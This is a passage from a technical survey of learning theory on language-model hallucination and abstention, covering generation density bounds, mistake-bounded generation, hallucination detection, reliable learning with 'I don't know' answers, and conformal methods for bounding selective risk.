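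Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, proved that some algorithm guarantees a share of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. Seven months later, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible. Even a generator that knows $K$ from the start cannot guarantee more, because it gets no credit for strings the adversary lists first, and the adversary can list about half of the strings in $K$ before the generator reaches them.

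So the same collection of whole numbers rules out full breadth but allows the highest density that any generator can guarantee. These results don't conflict, because full breadth concerns what the generator can output at one moment, while density measures what it outputs over an infinite run. A generator with a density of 1/2 can still omit half of all true statements over the entire run.

The later paper also drops the assumption that the adversary lists everything, which brings the setting closer to real training data, since those leave out most truths. If the listed strings make up a share of at least $\alpha$ of the language (again as a lower density), the generator can still guarantee a share of $\alpha/2$. Suppose the target contains every whole number except one odd number, and the adversary lists only even numbers. The generator cannot determine which odd number is missing, so it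 cannot reliably pick a candidate language that lies inside the target. It can still eventually stop making errors, for instance by naming ever larger numbers. Kleinberg and Wei show that, in general, the generator can do this by outputting strings on which a suitable finite group of candidates agree.

### Errors that never stop

All these results for countable collections let the generator stop making errors at some point. Deployed language models have not stopped. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors forever and limit only how often they occur. If $W_t$ is the number of rounds with a wrong output among the first $t$, a generator has hallucination rate at most $\beta$ when

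$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{W_t}{t} \leq \beta.$$

This changes nothing about validity for countable collections, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already reaches a rate of zero. The new results cover uncountable collections, which have too many candidates to fit even in an infinite list.

Even requiring the error rate to fall to zero is more permissive than requiring a finite number of errors. An example is a tree in which every node has two branches and a node at depth $d$ carries $d$ strings of its own. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the adversary lists one string from a node, the node's other strings are safe to output. The generator has to guess only when the adversary has listed all of a node's strings, and the adversary can then continue along whichever branch the generator did not choose. This forces an error at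 every node, so the errors never end, but they become rarer because deeper nodes carry more strings. Listing all the strings in the first 100 nodes of a path takes at least $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ rounds, and the first 1,000 nodes take at least 500,500, so the highest possible error rate falls from about 2% to 0.2% and continues towards zero.

For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which the lowest achievable rate is $\beta$. They do this by adding strings to the nodes that belong to some languages on a path and not to others. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers. Here the adversary always lists a number larger than any that either player has used, so it never goes on to list a number the generator has named, and the generator never produces a correct output.

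Allowing a generator more errors does not always let it cover more of the truth. Panigrahi and colleagues give a collection where it gains nothing. The candidates are all the sets of whole numbers that contain every power of 2, from 2 upwards. A generator that names only powers of 2 never errs, but the powers of 2 are a vanishing share of the whole numbers. Suppose it also guesses numbers that are not powers of 2. On odd rounds the adversary lists the smallest such number that neither player has used, and on even rounds it lists the next power of 2. The target is the set of all numbers the adversary lists. If the generator is the first to name a number that is not a power of 2, the adversary never lists that number, so the guess is false. The generator's correct outputs are therefore all powers of 2, and its density is zero however often it errs.

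The target in this proof depends on the generator's guesses, as in the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues. If coin tosses had decided in advance which other numbers belonged to the target, about half the guesses would be right, and guessing would add some breadth. The theorem excludes a guarantee that accepting more errors always increases breadth.

For every density $\alpha$ up to 1/2 and every rate $\beta$ above zero, there is also a collection for which some generator achieves density $\alpha$ at rate $\beta$. For that collection, no generator achieves a higher density, however often it errs, or a lower rate, however few new statements it produces.

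The error rate is the share of rounds in which the output is false, and the generator may repeat an output until the adversary lists it. If it outputs one true statement 98 times and two false statements once each, 2% of its outputs but two thirds of its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis for generators that cannot repeat an output, and find the same hierarchy of rates and densities.

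### Counting mistakes

In the original game, a generator that errs a million times and then never again is as successful as one that errs once. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, count the errors instead. Their simplest example has two candidate languages with a million strings in common. An adversary can list the common strings first and force an error in round 1,000,001, when the generator must choose between the two languages. But if the generator has output only common strings until then, this is its only mistake.

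For $N$ candidates, they give an algorithm that makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, rounded down, which is 19 for a million candidates. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each string the adversary has not yet listed, the generator adds up the weights of the candidates that contain it, and it outputs the string with the highest total. The adversary then lists a string. The weight of every candidate that lacks this string drops to zero, and the weight of each remaining candidate doubles if it does not contain the generator's output.

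The total weight never grows under this rule. The generator's string had at least as much support as the adversary's, so, excluding candidates that contain both strings, those with only the generator's string weigh at least as much as those with only the adversary's. The rule removes the first group and doubles the weight of the second, so the total stays at or below $N$. The weight of the true language doubles with every mistake and reaches $2^M$ after $M$ mistakes, so $2^M \leq N$.

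No algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes for every collection of $N$ candidates, because some collections form a branching tree in which each wrong choice eliminates only half of the remaining candidates. For an infinite list, a version of the method with unequal starting weights makes at most $3\log_2 i + \log_2(\pi^2/6)$ mistakes when the target is the $i$-th candidate, or 60 for the millionth. But with infinite lists, unlike finite collections, making few mistakes can conflict with making the last mistake early. To stop erring early when the target is near the top of the list, a generator has to keep guessing that it is one of the first few candidates, and each of those guesses is a mistake if the target is further down. For some lists, any algorithm with the best known guarantee for the time of the last mistake makes a number of mistakes proportional to $i$.

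These totals are much smaller than the error rates in the calibration-based bounds, which require a model to make statements about unfamiliar facts as often as its training data do. Here the generator is allowed to keep to statements supported by the largest weight of candidates. Its guarantee would be of little use to someone who wants to know the schoolteacher's birthday, since a generator can satisfy it without ever mentioning her.

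### Detecting falsehoods from true examples

A developer might let a model generate a wide range of statements and use a second program to detect its errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when such a program can exist. Their detector receives the adversary's list of true strings and may check whether the model can output a given string. In each round it outputs a verdict on whether the model can produce anything false, and from some round on, every verdict must be correct.

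They prove that such detection is possible exactly when the collection is identifiable. Identifiability is sufficient because, if an identification method eventually settles on $K$, the detector can go through all strings in order and look for one that the model can output but that is not in $K$. If such a string exists, the detector finds it after finitely many steps.

The proof of the converse runs the detector on each candidate language as though that language were the model's set of outputs. The adversary's examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true string, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one. Only $K$ passes both tests, so the first remaining candidate on the list is eventually $K$, and a working detector can therefore be used to solve the identification problem.

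A model that can output every whole number hallucinates if any number is missing from the set of correct outputs, and doesn't if none is. An adversary lists correct outputs for the detector but holds back one number until the detector reports a hallucination. It then lists that number, holds back another and repeats the process, so the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

Labelled errors make hallucination detection possible for every countable collection. If the adversary lists all strings, true and false, each with the correct label, the detector can report a hallucination once it sees a string labelled "false" that the model can output, and report none until then. A report of hallucination is then certain to be correct, but a later label can always overturn a clean verdict. Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples also make full breadth possible. In the whole-number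 example, the generator offers every unlisted number that has no "false" label, and needs at most one such label to be exactly right.

A model that must decide when to abstain faces the same problem as the detector. Suppose it drafts statements of every kind, tests each one, and withholds those that fail. If the test blocked every false statement and passed every true one, the model would have full breadth and make no errors. True examples alone cannot guarantee this result unless the collection is identifiable. This makes precise Bowen Xu's objection that a detector of doubtful answers also has to generalize.

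The theorem does not rule out a test that may also block true statements. If the test works like the memorizer and passes only statements the adversary has already listed, it classifies each true statement correctly once that statement is listed. True examples can therefore be enough for a model to become right about each individual statement, but they are not always enough for it to reach a point after which it is right about all statements at once.

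How serious this is depends on the kind of fact. Everybody has exactly one birthday, so each true date shows that 364 others are false. One candidate world's list of birthdays therefore cannot be a proper subset of another's, and any countable collection of such worlds is identifiable from true examples, although the examples must still include each date that the model cannot infer. True examples do not rule out invented references to published work in the same way. However many real books a library catalogue lists, it cannot prove that an invented one does not exist, because the catalogue may be incomplete.

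Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes examples of wrong answers. Their detector is eventually given every false string with a correct label. The support is qualitative, because they leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

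## Learning theory for learners that may say "I don't know"

Since the 1980s, learning theorists have worked out how many labelled examples various learners need, including learners that may respond "I don't know". For those learners, both the number of examples and whether learning is possible at all depend on how the penalty for abstaining compares with the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Never wrong and seldom silent

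In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, now called *probably approximately correct* or PAC learning, a learner receives random examples of an unknown rule, each with the right answer. With high probability, it must produce a rule that is right about nearly all further cases from the same source. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) lets the learner's program output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", but forbids any wrong definite answer, even if the random examples were unrepresentative. A program that always abstains meets this condition, so the paper also requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

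They illustrate this with the tax rule for who counts as someone's dependant. The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples so far, called the *version space*, and answers only when all the candidates agree. The candidates soon agree about a typical child at college, but they may still disagree about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, in which case the learner abstains. If the true rule is among the candidates, any answer they all give must be right.

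This standard rules out some very simple classes. Suppose a benefit goes to people whose age and income both lie within certain limits, which form a rectangle on a chart of age against income. An ordinary PAC learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. By the usual calculation, about 1,750 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% probability. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, showed that no finite number of examples is enough under Rivest and Sloan's standard.

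A very small rectangle shows why. If hardly anybody qualifies, all the examples will probably be negative. An ordinary learner then answers "No" to everyone and is nearly always right. But a tiny rectangle around any new point on the chart can avoid every example, so the next person might qualify. A learner that must never be wrong therefore has to abstain on everyone it has not seen.

According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), such results had led researchers to mostly abandon the model by the early 1990s. Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to get a score and answer "Yes" above some threshold, can also require many examples. For $d$ features spread evenly over a ball, a learner that never errs needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d+1)/2}$ examples. With ten features and abstention on 1% of cases, that is of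 the order of $10^{11}$, whereas an ordinary learner needs of the order of 1,000 for a 1% error rate. Most of the extra examples become unnecessary if the learner can also ask which of two cases has the higher score. For a wide range of distributions, the number it needs is then within a logarithmic factor of the ordinary one.

### 1,024 candidates

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, applied the same rule to questions that arrive one at a time and that an adversary may choose. The learner starts with a known class of candidate rules. One wrong answer fails the whole run. After each abstention the learner receives the right answer, and its score is the number of abstentions. In the older *mistake-bound* model, the learner must always answer, and its score is the number of wrong answers.

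Li and colleagues wanted abstentions to guide exploration. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes and observes the cost of each stretch it travels. An agent that guesses the unknown costs may take the second-best route forever. An agent that separates costs it can deduce from costs it can't will try the uncertain route and discover that it has the lowest cost.

To compare the two scores, suppose a bridge's maximum load is a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 1,023, which gives 1,024 candidate rules. Each question is whether the bridge can carry a certain load, and an engineer supplies the right answer afterwards. A learner that must answer every question can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each wrong answer eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes.

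A learner that must never be wrong has to abstain whenever two remaining candidates disagree, and each abstention may eliminate only one candidate. The adversary can ask whether the bridge can hold 1 tonne, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the bridge can hold 1,023 tonnes, the learner abstains 1,023 times, because each time the previous load might have been the limit.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum found in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) that allowing a single wrong answer changes this drastically. Their simplest method follows the majority if fewer than 32 candidates (the square root of 1,024) disagree with it, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the learner abstains at most 32 times before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, which take fewer than 32 further abstentions to separate, so the learner abstains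 at most 64 times in total.

Lowering the threshold as the learner uses up abstentions reduces this to about $\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}024}$, or 45. The learner starts with 45 abstentions. When $b$ remain, it can risk a mistake that would leave at most $b+1$ candidates, because separating those takes at most $b$ abstentions. It therefore answers with the majority if at most $b+1$ candidates disagree, and otherwise abstains, which eliminates at least $b+2$. Using all 45 abstentions would mean eliminating at least 47 candidates with the first, 46 with the second, and so on down to 3, for a total of at least 1,125. There are only 1,024 candidates, so the learner never uses all 45.

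In general, for a class of $|H|$ candidates and $k$ permitted mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that abstains at most $(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ times. For 1,024 candidates, the best of these bounds are:

| Wrong answers allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

The gap is even larger for other classes. If exactly one of 1,024 keys opens a lock, a learner that answers "No" until it is wrong makes one mistake and never abstains, while a learner that must never be wrong can again need 1,023 abstentions. For rules that require several of $n$ features to be present or absent together, Li and colleagues compare $n+1$ mistakes with a number of abstentions that grows like $2^{n/2}$. With 40 features, that means 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

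When abstentions are penalized less than mistakes, a learner that risks some of each can do better than one that always answers or one that never makes mistakes. Suppose some of 100 sensors each set off an alarm when they are on, and the learner has to work out which ones. A learner that always answers may make 100 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues describe a fast algorithm that makes $M \leq 50$ mistakes and at most $100 - 2M$ abstentions. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.3 for an abstention, the algorithm's total penalty is at most 50.

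*Knows What It Knows* is thus a special case in which a wrong answer has an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes. Xu and colleagues' definition, at the other end of the scale, treats an abstention as being as bad as a falsehood.

### When no candidate is right

So far the true rule has always been one of the candidates. Kalai, who later worked on the lower bounds for calibrated language models, dropped this assumption with Kanade and Mansour in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*. In *agnostic* learning, the right answers may follow none of the candidate rules, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best of them.

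Their main example is a spam filter, which can let some spam through but should almost never block a genuine message. A *positive-reliable* learner must keep such false alarms to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all messages. The share of messages that are spam it misses may be at most $\varepsilon$ higher than for the best filter in a chosen class that has no false alarms. A *fully reliable* learner must avoid both kinds of error, but may respond "?". Its benchmark is the most accurate classifier in a chosen class that can also respond "?" and never errs.

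Changing some labels turns an ordinary agnostic learner into a positive-reliable one. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the construction relabels each spam message as genuine with probability 49.5%. Calling a spam message spam then disagrees with its label 49.5% of the time, and calling it genuine disagrees 50.5% of the time, so missing spam adds only one percentage point to the error. Calling a genuine message spam always disagrees with its label, which adds 100 points. A learner that minimizes ordinary errors on the relabelled data will therefore avoid false alarms almost entirely.

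This guarantee does not ensure that the filter will catch any spam. If every filter in the class that blocks something also blocks a genuine message, the best reliable filter blocks nothing, and the learner may do the same.

### Free abstentions on unfamiliar questions

The online learners described above are penalized for every abstention, whatever the question. Against an adversary, a learner can keep incurring penalties forever, even in the bridge problem. If the limit may be any real number, the adversary can always ask about the middle of the range still in doubt, and the learner must either abstain or give an answer that the adversary can make wrong.

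*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) penalizes abstentions only on inputs that resemble the training data. In one example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 later receives scans of patients with COVID-19. The system is penalized for abstaining on an ordinary scan but not for abstaining on an unfamiliar kind of scan. The paper penalizes wrong answers on all the new inputs, which an adversary may choose after inspecting the trained classifier.

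Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs the whole batch of new inputs, without labels, before it answers any of them. Otherwise an adversary could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and repeat it throughout the batch. Rejectron works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs.
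3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule exists.

When the search ends, the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, because otherwise the search would have found the true rule. The algorithm seldom abstains on ordinary inputs, because it never abstains on a training example and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution.

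The bounds depend on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. It is 1 for the bridge and 4 for rectangles. With $n$ training examples and as many new inputs, the error rate and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs are both around $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and for some classes no algorithm does better. For $d = 10$ and a million examples, the formula gives a 99% probability that the learner answers at most 6.8% of the new inputs wrongly and abstains on at most 3.4% of ordinary ones.

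The 6.8% is a joint error rate, the share of all new inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. If it answers only a tenth of them, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong. But the small rectangle that forced a perfectly reliable learner to abstain on everyone doesn't prevent this learner from answering, because it may make a few errors and can see where the new inputs cluster.

In later work, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) applies a fixed penalty to every abstention, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. A learner can also accept or reject an entire batch. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this is as hard computationally as judging inputs one by one when the training distribution can be anything, so both tasks are intractable even for linear classifiers. *Efficient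 Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that Goldwasser and colleagues' problem is equivalent to reliable learning, which concerns one-sided errors like the spam filter's.

### A stream with injected questions

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) applied the same scoring to questions that arrive one at a time. Some are ordinary questions drawn from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The learner never finds out which are which. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions count only on ordinary questions.

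Much then depends on whether the learner has the ordinary distribution to work with. For a class with VC dimension 1, such as the bridge with any real limit, recent results give roughly these figures for a million questions:

| Setting | Wrong answers | Abstentions on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution known | at most 48 | at most 2 on average |
| Distribution unknown, injections fixed in advance | of the order of 1,000 | of the order of 1,000 |
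| Distribution unknown, labels arbitrary | of the order of 10,000 more than the best rule makes | of the order of 10,000 |

The first two rows come from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. In the second, a learner can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more. Over $T$ questions, it can limit mistakes to about $T^{\alpha}$ and ordinary abstentions to about $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. The third row, which leaves out logarithmic and class-dependent factors, comes from Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*. The result applies only to classes with additional structure, including linear classifiers and certain neural networks.

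In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) explain the jump from the first row to the second. Divide the million questions into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. One block, picked at random, consists of ordinary questions, and the adversary injects the questions in all the others. Each block draws on its own set of about 1,000 possible questions, exactly one of which has the answer "Yes", and the learner can't tell which until it comes up. (In more than a third of the blocks it never does.) Answering "No" is then wrong about once in 1,000 times. Abstaining also counts as an error once in 1,000 times, because that is the chance that the block is the ordinary one. Either way, the learner makes about 1/1,000 of an error per question on average, or about 1,000 errors in total. A learner with access to the ordinary distribution could recognize the ordinary block and abstain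 in all the others without making an error.

### Language models without a list of candidates

A developer can penalize a language model's abstentions this way without adopting the rest of the theory. The developer could penalize "I don't know" on questions users commonly ask but not on bizarre or hostile ones. A model that always abstains would then do badly, while one that declined only the bizarre or hostile questions would receive no penalty for abstaining. The developer would still have to decide whether a question like the one about the schoolteacher's birthday counts as common.

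The guarantees are harder to transfer, because most of them assume a known class of candidate rules that contains the true one. Suppose the bridge can carry less in freezing weather, and no candidate allows for this. After enough summer questions, all the remaining candidates may agree that it can carry 400 tonnes, and in January the learner will confidently give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues require their limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule lies outside the class, but they do not require accuracy in that case, so the learner would seldom abstain but could often be wrong. Nobody can list the candidate rules for everything users ask a language model, let alone check that the true rule is among them.

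Guarantees also weaken when the truth lies even slightly outside the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of both the training data and the new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee a total of errors and ordinary abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, that total can be around 10%. They also assume that the right answers stay the same between training and use, but the answers to some questions, such as who is prime minister, change.

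The number of labelled examples Rejectron needs is also a problem for large networks. A network with about a trillion parameters could plausibly have a VC dimension of a trillion. By the formula above, Rejectron would then need roughly $3 \times 10^{16}$ labelled examples to reduce its abstentions on ordinary inputs to 10% and its errors to 20%.

When facts follow no pattern, allowing a mistake also no longer saves many abstentions. Suppose an adversary asks for the birthdays of 1,000 strangers and reveals each date afterwards. A learner that may never err abstains 1,000 times, once per person, while a learner that must answer can be wrong 1,000 times. Allowing one mistake saves only one abstention, compared with 978 in the bridge example, because learning one person's birthday rules out no dates for anyone else.

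## Guarantees on the answers a model chooses to give

A developer who cannot list the candidate rules can still measure how often a finished model is wrong. Selective prediction takes a fixed model, attaches a confidence score to each answer, and replaces any answer that scores below a threshold with "I don't know". Most of its guarantees need no theory of how the model works, but they do need a sample of questions with known answers, similar to the questions users will ask.

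### The cost of abstaining

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in 1957 and 1970, in work on machines that recognize printed characters. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and an abstention some amount $c$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining exactly when

$$p > 1 - c.$$

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a false answer a loss of 1, and an abstention a loss of $c$. If $c = 0.2$, the model should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. If $c = 1$, an abstention is as bad as a false answer, as in the theorems of Xu and colleagues, so abstaining never helps. If $c = 0$, the model can never do better by answering than by abstaining.

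Chow's rule also gives the lowest possible error rate at any given coverage. If another rule skips a question with $p = 0.9$ and answers one with $p = 0.7$, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing the coverage. No such swap is possible only when a rule already answers the questions with the highest $p$, as Chow's rule does.

The penalties for wrong answers and abstentions are often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's setting with one where the developer caps selective risk and maximizes coverage under that cap. Nobody knows $p$ for a real model, so developers use a score instead. The score need not be a probability, as long as it ranks likelier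 answers above less likely ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the selective risk at each level of coverage as the threshold is lowered. At full coverage, the selective risk is the model's ordinary error rate. The risk drops quickly as coverage shrinks if the score is good, but the curve is flat if the score is unrelated to correctness.

A model that has learned to abstain by itself has no adjustable threshold, so it gives a single point on a plot of selective risk against coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the risk of such a model with that of the original model, thresholded to the same coverage. In preliminary experiments, training with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gave a lower average selective risk than thresholding the original model. The paper attributes the gain to how the trained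 model answers, not to how it abstains.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between risk and coverage for facts that follow some rule in a known class without exception. A learner can then have zero risk by answering only where all the rules that fit its examples agree, which is also Rivest and Sloan's principle. Its coverage depends on the class. If the bridge with an unknown maximum load is tested with 100 loads chosen uniformly at random from the possible range, the learner abstains only between the heaviest load that the bridge held and the lightest that it didn't, a gap that averages about 2% of the range. For the benefit that depends on age and income, the learner may have to abstain on everyone it has not seen.

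### A bound that holds with high probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv gave up both the known class and the zero risk. They start with a trained image classifier and $m$ labelled images that it has not seen, and choose a threshold as follows:

1. Sort the labelled images by the classifier's confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the images above the threshold and the errors among them.
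3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the risk at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta/k$, where $k$ is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Stop after about $\log_2 m$ rounds.

The result is a bound on selective risk that holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled images. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified 6.5% of them when it had to classify all. With about 5,000 labelled images and $\delta = 0.001$, they got these results on new images:

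| Target for selective risk | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

A guarantee of this kind takes a lot of labelled data. With 5,000 images, the search tries 13 thresholds and would need about 940 accepted images to certify a selective risk of 1%, even if the classifier made no errors.

As Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the search can miss a threshold that would have met the target, because raising the threshold does not always lower selective risk. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, its selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. The bound the search reports is still valid for the threshold it ends on, but may lie above the target.

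### Five percent of all questions or of all answers

In that example the joint error rate stays the same, because the number of questions is fixed and the model still gives the wrong answer. A higher threshold can lower the joint error rate but never raise it, so it is the easier of the two rates to control. Selective risk is more useful to someone who has just received an answer. If the joint error rate is 5% at 20% coverage, the selective risk is 25%, meaning that a quarter of the answers given are wrong.

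Terven and colleagues report almost exactly this case. They had Qwen3-14B answer questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and released an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. This is Chow's rule with abstention costs of 0.35 and 0.15. When the estimate came from the model's own confidence, average coverage was 20.2%, and selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, was 23.0%. With a separately trained selector, coverage rose to 30.9% and selective risk fell to 14.5%. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives joint error rates of 4.6% and 4.5%, so a cap on that rate would hardly distinguish the two systems.

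### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use a model's performance on labelled cases to provide a guarantee about the next case, and they work for any model. Some remove doubtful claims from an answer or make it less specific. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues adapted the approach to choosing between answering and abstaining.

The *calibration set* consists of $n$ questions with known answers. The main assumption is that these questions and the next user's question are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single pool satisfy this.

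To get a score, the model (Google's Gemini Pro in the experiments) generates its most likely answer and then ten more with some randomness. The *match count* is the number of those ten that the model classifies as agreeing with the first answer. The *expected match count* uses less compute. It prompts the model once for the number that agree and averages the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, so the score need not be a whole number.

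Let $W$ be the number of calibration questions that get a wrong answer at a given threshold, and $\alpha$ the target. The procedure picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 800 calibration questions and a target of 10%, $W$ can be at most 79. With a target of 5% and fewer than 19 questions, even $W = 0$ is too high, so the system abstains on every question.

This works because the next question is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ questions in the set made up of it and the calibration questions. If all $n+1$ answers were known, we could choose the lowest threshold at which at most a share $\alpha$ of the questions get a wrong answer. The next question would then get a wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$. The real procedure lacks the last answer, so it adds 1 to $W$, which counts the next question as answered wrongly. Its threshold is therefore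 at least as high as the one chosen with all the answers. Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer, so it can't increase the joint error rate, but it can increase selective risk.

Conformal abstention bounds the joint error rate, and only on average over possible calibration sets. An unrepresentative set can produce a threshold that is too low.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, given their schedule. They set aside a fifth of each for testing. The table below shows the average results with the largest calibration sets (800 and 3,200 questions). The last column is the joint error rate divided by coverage.

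| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error rate | Abstentions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer's text | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
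| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the answer's text | 3.8% | 61.4% | 10% |

Every joint error rate is within its target. But on TriviaQA, tightening the target from 20% to 10% made the expected-match-count system's answers *less* reliable, with 20% of them wrong instead of 16%. Per 100 questions, the stricter threshold withheld about 47 right answers in order to avoid seven wrong ones. (There were only 200 test questions, so the exact figures are rough.)

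Using the plain match count, the model met the 10% target only by abstaining every time. The highest possible score is ten matches out of ten, and evidently too many wrong answers received it. Checking whether samples agree doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently.

The same paper also gives versions that hold with high probability over the choice of calibration set, but these can make the model abstain much more often. On Temporal Sequences with a 10% target, one general-purpose bound made the model abstain on 98.7% of questions with 900 calibration questions, and on 28.7% with 3,200. The average guarantee required abstaining on about 12% in both cases.

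### Bounding selective risk for language models

Later work turned to the answers that users see. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives two guarantees, one on the probability that the model answers at all and one on the probability that an answer it gives is correct. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct (a selective risk of 25%), more than with any of the methods it was compared with.

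*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) bounds the average loss among the answers given, with 90% confidence. For factual questions, this average is the selective risk. The procedure tests the strictest threshold first, then lowers it step by step and stops at the first one it cannot certify. Unlike the binary search, this works even if the risk does not consistently rise or fall with the threshold.

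Kotte also derives a minimum for how often any such system must abstain. On TriviaQA, five small open models were wrong 44.1% of the time on average. Out of 100 questions they get about 56 right. If those 56 are to make up 90% of the answers given, there can be only 62 answers in total, so the system has to abstain on at least 38 questions even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. In general, with an error rate $\mu$ before any abstention and a target $\alpha$ below $\mu$,

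$$\text{abstention rate} \geq \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80.4% of the time, which puts the minimum at 78.2%.

Real scores are far from perfect. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical tests certified only 80 of them, and all 80 met their targets on the test data. Even with a target of 40%, Kotte could certify only 13% of the combinations for question answering.

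Some methods tune a threshold without offering a guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on held-out data in much the same way, but explicitly does not claim conformal validity for the resulting selective risk.

### Learning the threshold from thumbs up and thumbs down

A deployed system rarely has access to the correct answers. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume only that users mark the answers they receive as right or wrong. Their method doesn't require a calibration set or assume exchangeability, and an adversary may choose each question after observing the system's earlier behaviour.

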